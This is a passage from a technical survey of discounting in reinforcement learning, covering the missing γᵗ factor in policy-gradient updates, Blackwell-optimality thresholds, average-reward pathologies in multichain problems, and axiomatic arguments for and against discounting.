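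In Nota and Thomas's counterexample, the agent must use the same action probabilities in every state. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and taking it in the second state leads to a reward of 100 later. Action 2 gives nothing in the first state but a larger immediate reward than action 1 in the second, say 2. Action 1 is better both at γ = 0, where only the first reward counts, and without discounting, where the 100 counts too. The usual update, however, adds an advantage of 1 for action 1 in the first state to an advantage of 2 for action 2 in the second, and so favours action 2. The agent ends up with a total reward of 2 instead of 101, and with nothing on the first step. No mixture of the two actions does worse on either the discounted or the undiscounted objective. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, and say that longer problems can produce the same failure with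 γ at 0.99 or higher.

They also checked every policy-gradient algorithm in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight dropped the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed this out. Three of the papers made false statements about the update, including the one that introduced Soft Actor-Critic, which said that such methods maximise average reward instead.

This weakens the defence of discounting as people practise it. The start-state objective is legitimate, but a researcher who runs one of these eight programs with γ = 0.99 is not following that objective's gradient.

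The loss in discounted score is often small. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which two states look alike but need opposite actions. The best policy takes each action half of the time. The usual update settles on a probability of γ/(1 + γ) for one of the actions, which achieves a fraction 4γ/(1 + γ)² of the best discounted score. That fraction is 0.89 at γ = 0.5 and more than 0.997 at γ = 0.9.

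Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, proved more generally that the usual update still reaches the best discounted policy if every state has its own parameters and the agent keeps returning to every state. In that case a single policy is best from every state, so giving a state the wrong weight changes only how fast the agent learns there. With shared parameters, they could not guarantee the best policy, but they showed that the gap between the usual update and the true gradient, after rescaling, shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. In their tests with neural networks, the version without the factor often learned faster at the lower discount factors, though not in every setting.

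### Experiments with and without the factor

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) studied what neural networks learn about their inputs to find out why an update that is wrong in theory would learn faster. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method in which one network, the actor, represents the policy and another, the critic, estimates values. They ran it on simulated robots in MuJoCo, with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode, and averaged each result over 30 runs.

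The first of the two goals considered is to maximize the undiscounted total reward for the episode, which is how researchers usually score these robots. In theory, the critic then shouldn't discount either. But on six robot tasks, the best discount factor for the critic was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually made performance worse.

The standard explanation is that discounting reduces noise. One experiment tested whether anything else was involved by giving the critic extra sampled transitions from each state, which should make its targets less noisy. The extra samples did little harm with a discount factor of 0.99, but with a factor of 1 they significantly reduced performance on four of the six tasks. The critic was apparently worse at estimating values for states it had not trained on.

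In a second test, without discounting, the critic predicted the sum of the next H rewards, and the best H was usually below 1,024. But when the network had to learn the sums for all horizons up to 1,024 together, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. The researchers concluded that a longer horizon needs different internal features, which are harder to learn. So a lower γ can help even after one allows for noise, but this is an argument for γ as a setting of the learning method, since the owner in this scenario doesn't discount.

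In the second scenario, the owner wants the discounted sum itself. The experiment compared ordinary PPO, which drops γᵗ, with DisPPO, a corrected version that includes it. The twelve tasks paired two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with six discount factors from 0.9 to 0.995. PPO did better on eight of the twelve, even though the score was the discounted return that DisPPO was designed to maximise.

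The researchers suspected that PPO benefited from learning useful features from late steps, which DisPPO almost ignores. They built a third version, AuxPPO, in which late steps train a second policy that shares the network's lower layers but never controls the robot. AuxPPO roughly matched PPO on five of the eight tasks, although its benefit was unclear for Ant at the three lowest discount factors.

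They then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05. At γ = 0.99 this happens after 299 steps. Rewards after that point hardly affect the discounted score, but training on them now pushes the agent toward the wrong behavior. PPO performed much worse than both of the other versions on ten of the twelve tasks.

Dropping the factor γᵗ therefore helps when late experience resembles early experience and hurts when the two conflict. Someone with a real discount factor can use methods that respect it, and the experiments with flipped rewards show that these methods can matter. But all of these agents start a new episode after at most 1,000 steps, which resets γᵗ to 1. In a continuing task γᵗ never resets, so DisPPO could learn from only the first few hundred steps of a single run.

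### The same test applied to average reward

The 2019 objection to discounted value is that it gives each policy a separate number for each state. In a multichain problem, the same objection applies to average reward. Suppose a firm ships identical controllers to two sites, and a controller never moves from one site to the other. Action a gives a reward of 1 per step at the first site and 0 at the second, while b does the reverse. If the controller cannot tell the sites apart, always choosing a averages 1 at the first site and 0 at the second, and always choosing b averages 0 at the first and 1 at the second.

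| Policy | Average from site 1 | Average from site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 |

Each policy is better than the other from one of the two starts, so they can't be ranked. A controller that could tell which site it was at could earn 1 at both. As with discounting, the problem comes from combining a partial order with a restricted set of policies.

Average reward can also change sharply when the policy changes only slightly. Suppose an agent earns 1 on each step that it stays where it is, but earns nothing ever again once it leaves. If it never leaves, its average reward is 1. If it has a fixed positive probability of leaving on each step, however small, it is certain to leave eventually, so its average reward is 0.

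| Chance of leaving per step | Average reward | Discounted value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 90.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 49.7 |

For someone who cares only about the infinite long run, the jump is correct. But a chance of 0.0001 means about 10,000 rewards before the end, and none of them affects the average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can also make learning with gradient methods inefficient, since a tiny change in the policy may change the average drastically.

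A jump in average reward can even leave a problem without a best policy, although every policy has a well-defined average reward. Suppose an agent presses a button with the same probability ε on every step. It starts in a waiting room, where it earns nothing, and its first press moves it permanently to a workroom. There it earns 1 on each step unless it presses the button. For any ε above 0, its average reward is 1 − ε, so a smaller ε is always better. But at ε = 0 the agent never leaves the waiting room and averages 0, so policies can get arbitrarily close to an average of 1 but none reaches it.

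Naik and colleagues write that under average reward there is always an optimal representable policy. This is false in this example, which their assumptions exclude. The start-state objective is continuous here, so it does have an optimal representable policy. At γ = 0.99 the best ε is 1/11, with a value of about 82.

Researchers who prefer average reward have three usual replies. One is to assume that the problem is unichain, which makes the average reward the same from every starting state and removes the jumps. This assumption is reasonable for many machines that can always return to normal operation, but Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that verifying it is NP-hard even with a complete description of the problem.

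Another reply is to average over the starting states. If 60 percent of the controllers go to site 1, always choosing a scores 0.6 and always choosing b scores 0.4. This restores a total order, but it uses the starting distribution that the critics rejected when defenders of discounting used it. The critics can reply that a controller at site 1 stays there forever, so its starting place deserves weight in a way that a warehouse controller's first 300 hours may not. This distinction is fair, but critics who make it give up the claim that average reward needs no information about the start.

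The remaining reply is to consider only policies that give every action a positive probability, as many neural networks already do. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, proved that average reward changes continuously across these policies, because the states the agent eventually leaves for good and the states it can keep returning to are the same under all of them.

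Using this fact, they derived what they believe is the first policy-gradient theorem for multichain problems. In states that recur, an action matters through its differential value, and the theorem weights each state by the long-run share of time spent there. In states the agent will leave for good, an action matters only through the average reward of wherever the agent ends up, and the weight is the expected number of visits.

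Lee and Ryu also require every action to have at least some fixed probability α, to keep certain constants in their convergence proofs finite. A best policy always exists within this smaller set. In the button problem, α = 0.01 gives a best average of 0.99, close to the limit of 1. But the agent that should never leave must now leave with a probability of at least α on each step, so it averages 0 instead of the 1 it would average by always staying.

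## How close to one the discount factor must be, 2019 to 2026

If an agent can represent every policy and γ is above the problem's Blackwell threshold, every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal and therefore has the highest average reward. So an engineer who discounts only for convenience might choose a very high γ to avoid the dispute, but would have to find out how high the threshold is and then get the agent to learn well at a γ above it, which is often harder than at a lower one.

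### Long delays and near-ties

In the two-loop problem the threshold is 0.841. To see what determines it, let each loop take L steps, and let the left loop pay a at once and the right loop pay a larger reward b on its last step. The two choices are equally good when bγ^(L−1) = a, so the agent switches at

$$\gamma = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/(L-1)}.$$

| Steps per loop | Threshold for rewards 1 and 2 | Threshold for rewards 1 and 1.01 |
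|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.9975 |
| 50 | 0.986 | 0.9998 |
| 500 | 0.9986 | 0.99998 |

At the threshold, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is roughly (L − 1)/ln(b/a). It grows in proportion to the delay, and without limit as the two rewards approach each other.

An owner who wants a high average reward can ignore a high threshold caused by a near-tie, but not one caused by a long delay. At γ = 0.99, an agent with five-step loops and rewards of 1 and 1.01 wrongly goes left, but it loses only 1 percent of the available average reward. With 500-step loops and rewards of 1 and 2, it also goes left and loses half of the available average reward.

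An agent that maximizes discounted return can forgo almost all the reward available to it when that reward takes many steps to reach. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019), a paper marked as work in progress, studies an agent that can either stay where it is for a tiny reward of ε per step or travel for H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Staying has the higher discounted value whenever ε is greater than γ^H. At γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, γ^H is about 0.00004, so the agent stays for a reward of 0.0001 per step, one ten-thousandth of what it could earn per step after traveling.

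The threshold in this problem is the H-th root of ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.955 for a journey of 100 steps and 0.9954 for 1,000. An engineer can't calculate the threshold without knowing how far away the good place is and how large its reward is, which the agent is supposed to discover. A γ drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 has only a 4.5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold for the shorter journey and a 0.5 percent chance for the longer one.

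Denis adds that knowing the threshold may not be enough, because many algorithms guarantee only a nearly optimal policy. For the 1,000-step journey with γ = 0.9955, just above the threshold, the value is 2.44 for travelling, 2.22 for staying, and 222 for an agent already at the good place. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 0.25 of the best value, about a tenth of a percent of 222, can therefore stay forever and still meet its guarantee. Denis reports experiments in which algorithms with such guarantees failed in this way.

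### A threshold that guarantees the answer

Under Blackwell's definition, each Blackwell-optimal policy has a lowest discount factor from which it remains optimal up to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave an example in which solving at this discount factor can yield a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal, and they found papers that had assumed this couldn't happen.

An agent chooses once among three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The second gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8 on successive steps, for a discounted return of 6γ − 8γ². The third gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9, for a discounted return of (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The second action is better than the first only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is optimal from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action ties with the first, so software that solves the problem there may choose the third, which is worse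 than the first at every other discount factor.

Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore defined the threshold as the smallest discount factor above which the set of discount-optimal policies is exactly the set of Blackwell-optimal ones. In this example, it is 3/4. They proved that every finite problem has such a threshold below 1, because there is a last discount factor at which the values of two different policies cross or touch. A tie at a single value of γ would rarely matter in practice, but a guarantee has to rule it out.

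Raising γ step by step until the best policy stops changing doesn't prove that γ is high enough. A policy that is best at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 may still be worse than another at 0.9999. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed that, for any list of values between 0 and 1, they can construct a problem in which the best policy switches between two policies at each value on the list. They choose the rewards along a chain of states so that their discounted sum passes through 1 at exactly those values.

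Grand-Clément and Petrik proved that the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1 even in a problem with two states, two actions and no randomness. For instance, suppose an agent can stay in one state and receive a reward of 1 per step, or give up one step's reward to move to another state and receive 1.001 per step forever. Moving is better only when γ is above 1/1.001, or about 0.999, and a smaller difference between the rewards would push the threshold higher. Any general bound must therefore depend on how small the differences between rewards can be, as well as on the number of states.

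### Keeping the roots of a polynomial apart

Grand-Clément and Petrik obtained such a bound by assuming that all rewards and probabilities are fractions. As in Blackwell's proof, each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so two values N₁/D₁ and N₂/D₂ are equal when

$$N_1(\gamma)\,D_2(\gamma) - N_2(\gamma)\,D_1(\gamma) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. Multiplying it by a suitable number makes all its coefficients integers. The polynomial always has a root at γ = 1, because both denominators are zero there.

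So the last crossing and the number 1 are two roots of the same polynomial. A 1979 theorem by Siegfried Rump gives a minimum distance between different roots of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients, based on its degree and the size of its coefficients. The last crossing must be at least that far below 1. Solving one discounted problem is therefore enough to find an average-optimal policy for any finite problem with fractional data, with no assumptions about which states lead to which. Allamigeon and colleagues note that a 2009 paper by Andersson and Miltersen used a related argument for two-player games, which include these problems as a special case.

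The guaranteed distance between γ and one is tiny. For the two-loop problem, which has nine states and whole-number rewards of at most 2, the formula gives a 1 − γ of about 10⁻¹³², while the actual threshold is at 1 − γ = 0.159.

Later work tightened the bound considerably. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, improved it and gave the first thresholds for the criteria between average and Blackwell optimality. In 2026 Allamigeon and colleagues improved it again and corrected an argument in the 2025 paper that relied on a number theory theorem whose author had omitted a necessary condition. Both papers also cover games in which two opponents take turns controlling the system.

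Allamigeon and colleagues compare far fewer policies than earlier proofs, which considered every pair. They need only consider changes of action in a single state, because a policy is discount-optimal exactly when no such change would improve it. At the threshold, some such change must leave the policy's value unchanged. Testing a change requires only the values of the existing policy, which share one denominator. The resulting polynomials have degree at most n − 1, about half the earlier degree, and much smaller coefficients.

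They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, so that γ = 1 becomes ρ = 0. It is easy to show that the roots of a polynomial stay away from zero, using an argument that goes back to Cauchy. Suppose that

$$b_0 + b_1\rho + b_2\rho^2 + \cdots = 0,$$

where the coefficients are whole numbers between −H and H and b₀ is not zero. Then b₀ has a size of at least 1, so the other terms must add up to at least 1 in size to cancel it. Their sum is at most H(ρ + ρ² + …), which is less than 1 if ρ is below 1/(2H). There is therefore no positive root below 1/(2H). (If b₀ is zero, one first divides the polynomial by ρ as often as necessary.)

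Let W be the size of the largest reward, with all rewards written as whole numbers, and let M be a common denominator of the transition probabilities. By counting certain tree-like diagrams of the transitions, Allamigeon and colleagues limited the size of the coefficients and proved that every discount factor satisfying

$$\frac{1}{\rho} > 4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}$$

is above the Blackwell threshold. The last factor is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding down, and it roughly doubles with each extra state. The quantity 1/ρ is one less than the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

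For the two-loop problem, W is 2, M is 1 and the last factor is 252, so any 1/ρ above 2,016 is enough. That is a γ of about 0.9995, which is still well above 0.841 but which an engineer could use.

### A lottery with ten states

The factor M^(n−1) makes the bound enormous when transitions are random, and Allamigeon and colleagues proved that the factor is unavoidable. In a version of their example, an agent in the first of ten states can wait and earn nothing, or pay a fee of 1 to play a lottery. To win, it must pass nine stages, and it passes each with probability 1/10. If it fails at any stage, it returns to the first state and must pay again to play. A win earns 1 per step forever.

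On average, the agent pays the fee a billion times before it wins, and the prize is worth about 1/ρ. Playing is therefore better than waiting only if 1/ρ is above about a billion, so 1 − γ must be below about 10⁻⁹. At any lower discount factor, the best discounted policy is to wait forever, which gives an average reward of 0 instead of 1.

If the agent in this example acts every five minutes, like the data-centre controller, it should expect to lose money for more than 10,000 years before it wins. An owner who discounts at 5 percent a year would refuse to play, and few people would call that a mistake. Someone who favours average reward could still call the example a complete failure of discounting at γ = 0.999999, but the threshold is so high because average reward gives no weight to losses that last longer than any real business.

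In earlier examples with random transitions, the required horizon grew like 2^(n/3), which is about a thousand steps for n = 30 states. With the same number of states, a lottery with a probability of 1/2 at each stage requires over 500 million steps. The table lists the strongest proved results, where c and C are constants that do not depend on n.

| Problem | Goal | Some problems need a 1/ρ of at least | A 1/ρ above this is always enough |
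|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | Average reward | About Wn/2, from two loops with rewards W − 1 and W | About (2/3)Wn³ |
| No randomness, W fixed | Blackwell | exp(c(n ln n)^(1/3)) | exp(C√n ln n) |
| Random transitions | Blackwell | (2W − 1)M^(n−1) | 4WM^(n−1) times the binomial factor |

The first row improves on a 1996 result by Uri Zwick and Michael Paterson, who proved that a horizon of 8Wn³ is enough for average reward in deterministic games. The gaps in the other two rows are open problems. Allamigeon and colleagues showed that their limits on the polynomials' degree and coefficients are essentially as tight as possible, so closing those gaps will require a different kind of argument.

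When transitions are deterministic, choosing a weaker criterion than Blackwell optimality greatly lowers the bound on 1/ρ. For 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 and 1, a 1/ρ of about 670,000 guarantees the highest average reward, 16 million also guarantees bias optimality, and 320 million guarantees the next order in Veinott's hierarchy. Each further order adds roughly one power of n to the bound. When transitions are random, the bound for every order still contains M^(n−1). The lottery example shows why, since its two policies differ even in average reward.

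Allamigeon and colleagues observe that probabilities estimated as frequencies in a data set naturally have a common denominator. With 1,000 observations of each action in each state, M is 1,000. But collecting ten times as much data multiplies M by 10 and the bound by 10^(n−1), although the environment has not changed. The bound also applies only to the estimated model, and the true environment may have a higher threshold.

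### The cost of a high discount factor

Whether an extreme γ is computationally practical depends on how the engineer solves the problem. When all the rewards and probabilities are known, Grand-Clément and Petrik can write the discounted problem as a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The best methods then take time that grows with the number of digits in γ, not with the horizon. Even their extreme bound has a manageable number of digits, so they obtained a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies.

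Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 decimal digits, so if 1 − γ is 10⁻¹⁸, it rounds γ to exactly 1.

Simpler methods pay for the horizon directly. Policy iteration computes the values of the current policy, switches to better actions, and repeats. For a turn-based deterministic game with n positions and m possible moves, it needs at most

$$\frac{6m}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{n}{1-\gamma}$$

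rounds. With 100 positions, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases this limit about 150 times. Agents that learn from experience can fare worse. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods for unknown environments whose cost grows with the cube of the horizon, so the same change in γ would multiply the cost by about a million.

These limits describe the worst case. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) studied deterministic games designed by an adversary, with a little random noise then added to every reward. They proved that the noise usually breaks near-ties by enough to keep the threshold well away from 1. A version of policy iteration that works through discount factors of the form 1 − e^(−k) then solves the game in polynomial time on average, for both discounted and average reward.

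The result holds only when transitions are deterministic. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that policy iteration can remain slow in Markov decision processes even with noisy rewards. The lottery example suggests why, since a small change in the fee or prize barely affects a threshold that comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of winning.

### When the agent can represent only some policies

All these bounds assume that the agent can choose its action freely in each state. If the agent shares parameters between states, there may be no γ below 1 at which one policy is best from every state, and therefore no threshold for γ to exceed. This happens in the alternating two-state example with equal rewards.

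The start-state objective removes that obstacle if the agent has finitely many policies. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) proved that a threshold below 1 then exists for tasks of limited length. The reason is that each policy's score is a polynomial in γ, and finitely many polynomials cross only finitely many times. In a continuing task with finitely many states, the scores are ratios of polynomials, so Blackwell's counting argument gives the same conclusion. But the sharper bounds of 2026 do not carry over, because their proof changes the action in one state at a time, which an agent that shares parameters across states often cannot do.

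One of their examples compares three policies. Two always reach the goal, one of them slightly sooner on average, while the third is fastest but succeeds only with probability p. The faster reliable policy reaches the goal in three steps with probability 1 − q and in four with probability q. It scores (1 − q)γ² + qγ³, while the risky policy scores pγ. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the reliable policy scores higher when γ is above 0.915. The two reliable policies tie without discounting, so a γ between 0.915 and 1 favors the faster one without reducing the probability of success.

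Ayoub and colleagues used this to train language models to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning. They discounted the reward for a correct answer according to the length of the reasoning, and searched for the lowest γ that did not reduce accuracy during training. On a set of school problems, one model's answers became 22 percent shorter and its accuracy stayed at 91 percent. On harder sets, accuracy mostly held steady or rose, but on one set it fell slightly for both models they tested, from 36.9 to 35.7 percent for one of them.

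Their method suggests a practical way to deal with the unknown threshold by measuring the goal directly and adjusting γ until the results suffer. It worked because they could check whether each answer was correct after a short episode. In a continuing task with rare rewards, measuring the average may take as long as the delay that caused the difficulty. The search also uses repeated halving, which assumes that accuracy changes in one direction as γ rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik's alternating policies show that this need not be true.

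Most neural networks can express a continuous range of policies, so there may be no threshold even under the start-state objective. For example, if the heating controller must use the same setting day and night, its best setting keeps moving towards 0.5 as γ approaches 1. No setting is therefore Blackwell-optimal, but at a high γ the loss in average reward is negligible.

In the button problem, too, the best probability of pressing keeps falling as γ rises, from 1/11 at γ = 0.99 to 1/101 at γ = 0.9999, while the agent's average reward increases from 0.91 to 0.99. In both problems, a high γ is good enough for an owner who accepts a small loss, though no γ gives the exact answer.

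### When the agent cannot see the state

Weakening the requirement from exactly best to nearly best also works for agents that see only partial signals of the state but remember everything they have seen and done. In 2002, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* that for any tolerance ε above zero, such an agent has a strategy that scores within ε of the best possible at every discount factor close enough to 1. The score is the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes it comparable with reward per step. The strategy's average reward is also within ε of the best possible over any sufficiently long period. The proof requires finitely many states, actions and signals.

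They also showed that the tolerance is necessary. In their example, an agent starts in a barren state and receives no signals, so it never finds out whether it has moved. One action, "try", pays nothing but has an even chance of moving the agent to a rich state, which it never leaves. The other action, "collect", pays 1 in the rich state and nothing in the barren one.

After N tries, the chance that the agent is still stuck is 1/2^N. If it then collects forever, its average reward is 1 − 1/2^N. One more try costs a step but halves the risk of earning nothing forever, so it is worthwhile when

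$$\gamma > \frac{2^{N+1}-2}{2^{N+1}-1}.$$

An agent that makes all its tries first should make 6 at γ = 0.99 and 13 at γ = 0.9999. The best number of tries keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single strategy is optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

Average reward does have an optimal strategy in this example, which is to try on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and collect on all the others. The agent tries infinitely often, so it is certain to escape eventually, but the tries become rare enough that the average is still exactly 1. For any tolerance, this strategy also comes within that tolerance of the best discounted score once γ is high enough. Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether every problem of this kind has a single strategy that works for all tolerances.

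## What axioms say about the choice of criterion, 2003 to 2026

Raising γ makes a discounted agent behave more like one that maximises average reward, but this doesn't settle which criterion an owner should choose. One way to decide is to list conditions, or axioms, that a sensible ranking of reward streams should meet, and work out which criteria meet them. Koopmans derived discounting from such axioms in 1960. Since 2003, other researchers have looked for axioms that lead to alternatives to discounting, or that allow several criteria at once.

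Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous score for infinite reward streams can both rise with every improvement and stay the same when two periods swap rewards. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that even without continuity, no rule that gives every infinite stream a real number can meet both conditions.

### Too many streams for one number line

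The proof uses a construction by Wacław Sierpiński. It lists all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, one per period. For any number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the stream whose reward is 1 in each period whose fraction is below r and 0 in every other period. Let S⁺(r) be the same stream with one zero raised to 1, so S⁺(r) must score higher than S(r).

Let s be any number above r. S(s) has a 1 in every period where S(r) does, and in infinitely many others. We can move the extra 1 in S⁺(r) to one of those other periods without changing the stream's score, and S(s) is plainly better than the rearranged stream. The score of S⁺(r) therefore lies between the scores of S(r) and S(s).

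This means every r must have its own interval of scores, from S(r) to S⁺(r), and no two of these intervals can overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

No small decision problem produces such strange streams. But much simpler ones cause the same trouble for an owner who cares first about average reward and then, if the averages tie, about finite bonuses. Suppose an agent earns c on every step, with or without a bonus of 1 on the first step. The bonus must raise the score, yet any higher c must beat both versions. So every c needs its own interval, and again there are too many of them. (If an agent has only finitely many policies, an engineer can number them from worst to best, but the numbering has to change with each problem.)

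An owner therefore has to give something up.

| Criterion | Every improvement counts | All periods count alike | One number per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average overtaking | Yes | Yes | No |

Bias optimality belongs with average overtaking because the two select the same policies in finite problems. Full Blackwell optimality nearly belongs there too, but it ranks an early bonus above the same bonus received later, so it doesn't treat all periods quite equally.

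*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2007) weakens the requirement that improving a single period must raise a stream's score. It requires one stream to score higher than another only if it is better in infinitely many periods and worse in at most finitely many. The paper proves that no single-number score meets even this condition, and that none can reproduce the overtaking criterion.

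Average reward must therefore give no weight to some gains that never stop. If an agent earns an extra 1 on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its total gain grows without limit, but the gaps between these rewards widen so quickly that its long-run average doesn't rise. An owner who adopts average reward is indifferent to this endless gain, as well as to any finite one.

Naik and colleagues complained in 2019 that discounted control with function approximation lacked a function that gives each policy a number. Average overtaking also has no such function that works for every possible stream. A complete ranking without numbers is hard to use instead, because nobody can explicitly define one that meets both conditions and compares every pair of streams of 0s and 1s, according to a 2010 proof by Lauwers that Jonsson cites.

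### Five axioms for an owner who does not discount

Policies that use the same rule at every step produce much tamer streams. In a finite problem, their expected rewards settle into a repeating cycle, and average overtaking can compare any two of them. Jonsson asked whether some other criterion without discounting could do as well, and proposed five axioms:

- An improvement in any period makes a stream better.
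- Swapping the rewards of two periods leaves a stream as good as before.
- Suppose we replace all rewards after period n with zero in two streams. If one stream is then better for every large enough n, it is at least as good when we leave both streams whole.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
- Adding the same stream of rewards to both does not change their ranking.

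Jonsson proved that if a ranking meets all five axioms, any policy that is optimal under it among such fixed rules is also average-overtaking optimal. That policy therefore has the highest average reward and, among policies that tie on average reward, the highest differential value.

The alternating streams show how the axioms produce this result. The agent can take u, which is 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, or take c first and then u. Suppose an owner considers c followed by u at least as good as u alone. Putting another c in front of both streams preserves the ranking, so c, c, u is at least as good as c, u, which is at least as good as u. But u is itself 2, 0 followed by u. Subtracting the shared rewards from the third period onwards leaves

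$$(c,\ c,\ 0,\ 0,\ \ldots) \quad \text{at least as good as} \quad (2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ \ldots).$$

By the swapping axiom, (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1). Adding 1 to the first period of each makes (2, 0) as good as (1, 1). So (c, c) must be at least as good as (1, 1), which means c is at least 1. The same steps show that c is at most 1 for an owner who considers u alone at least as good. Anyone who accepts the axioms and has a preference here must switch at c = 1, whereas a discounter switches at a higher c.

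The axioms don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The ordinary overtaking criterion meets all five, yet no policy is optimal under it when c is between 0 and 2. One of Jonsson's two ways to guarantee an optimal policy is to require that the owner can compare every pair of streams that fixed rules produce, and to add a continuity condition. Jonsson concedes that these additions are made only because the proof needs them.

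The other is a compensation principle, under which delaying a stream by one period and filling the gap with its average reward leaves the owner exactly as well off. With this principle, only the axioms about improvements and about adding the same stream are still needed. It directly makes c = 1 the break-even point for the alternating streams, but the five axioms already rule out every other amount, so the principle adds only the assumption that a break-even point exists.

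None of this refutes discounting. A discounted sum violates only one of the five axioms, the one about swapping periods, and someone who wants rewards early has no reason to accept that axiom. Average reward also violates only one, the requirement that every improvement counts.

The results have limits even for an owner who accepts all five axioms. They apply only to streams of expected rewards, so they leave out aversion to risk. Jonsson also could not determine whether the theorem still holds in finite problems when policies may change their rule over time. And an optimal policy must still be best from every state. If both actions in the alternating two-state example pay 1, average overtaking favours always choosing a when starting from state 1 and always choosing b when starting from state 2. An agent that must act the same way in both states therefore has no best policy, as under discounting.

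### The walker on the cliff

Jonsson's owner doesn't discount, but Pitis asked whether an owner who does should use the same γ everywhere, and gave an example in which no fixed γ works. In it, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The owner values staying on the low path forever at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can never climb back.

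The owner also assigns values to some mixed plans. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, two jumps in a row are worth 70, or 60 if the agent first waits one step.

Suppose an engineer models this with one state per path and a fixed γ. Let m be the reward for a step along the middle path and h the reward for a step along the high one. The values of the plans that wait one step require

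$$m + 80\gamma = 70, \qquad h + 70\gamma = 60, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m - h = 10(1-\gamma).$$

Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by 1 − γ. This makes the middle path worth 10 more than the high path at every γ, although the owner considers it worth 50 less.

One could reply that the owner's values are irrational. Pitis answered with seven axioms of rational choice that these values satisfy. They apply to prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy, and to lotteries between prospects. The first four are versions of the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced for choice under uncertainty in the 1940s:

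1. The owner never prefers p to q and also q to p.
2. If p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
3. Mixing p and q with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, does not reverse a preference between them.
4. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.

Together these imply that the owner ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function. The other three concern planning:

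5. If two policies produce the same behaviour from a state, the owner is indifferent between them there.
6. The owner ranks plans in the same way just before an action and just after it, before learning where it led.
7. If the agent follows one plan for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

Pitis also assumes that preferences don't depend on the time or on what happened earlier. A designer can satisfy this assumption by including the relevant history in the state.

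The discount comes from the sixth axiom. The owner has one utility scale for plans before an action and another for plans after it, and both rank all lotteries identically. Two such scales can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The utility before taking action a in state s is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected utility afterwards:

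$$U(s, a, \pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(s', \pi)\right].$$

The constant R is the reward, and the multiplier Γ acts as a discount factor. The argument does not require Γ to be the same for every action. In the cliff example, each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5, so the total is 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50. Each step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a Γ of 0.875, and the other actions can all have a Γ of 0.9.

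Γ can even exceed 1. Suppose that on each step along the high path the agent has an even chance of slipping to the middle path, from where its prospects are worth 80. With a Γ of 1.2, the utility U of trying to stay up satisfies

$$U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80),$$

so U is 182.5. Because the agent stays up only half of the time, each further step on the high path counts for 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6, as much as the one before. The seventh axiom requires only that discounting prevails in the long run.

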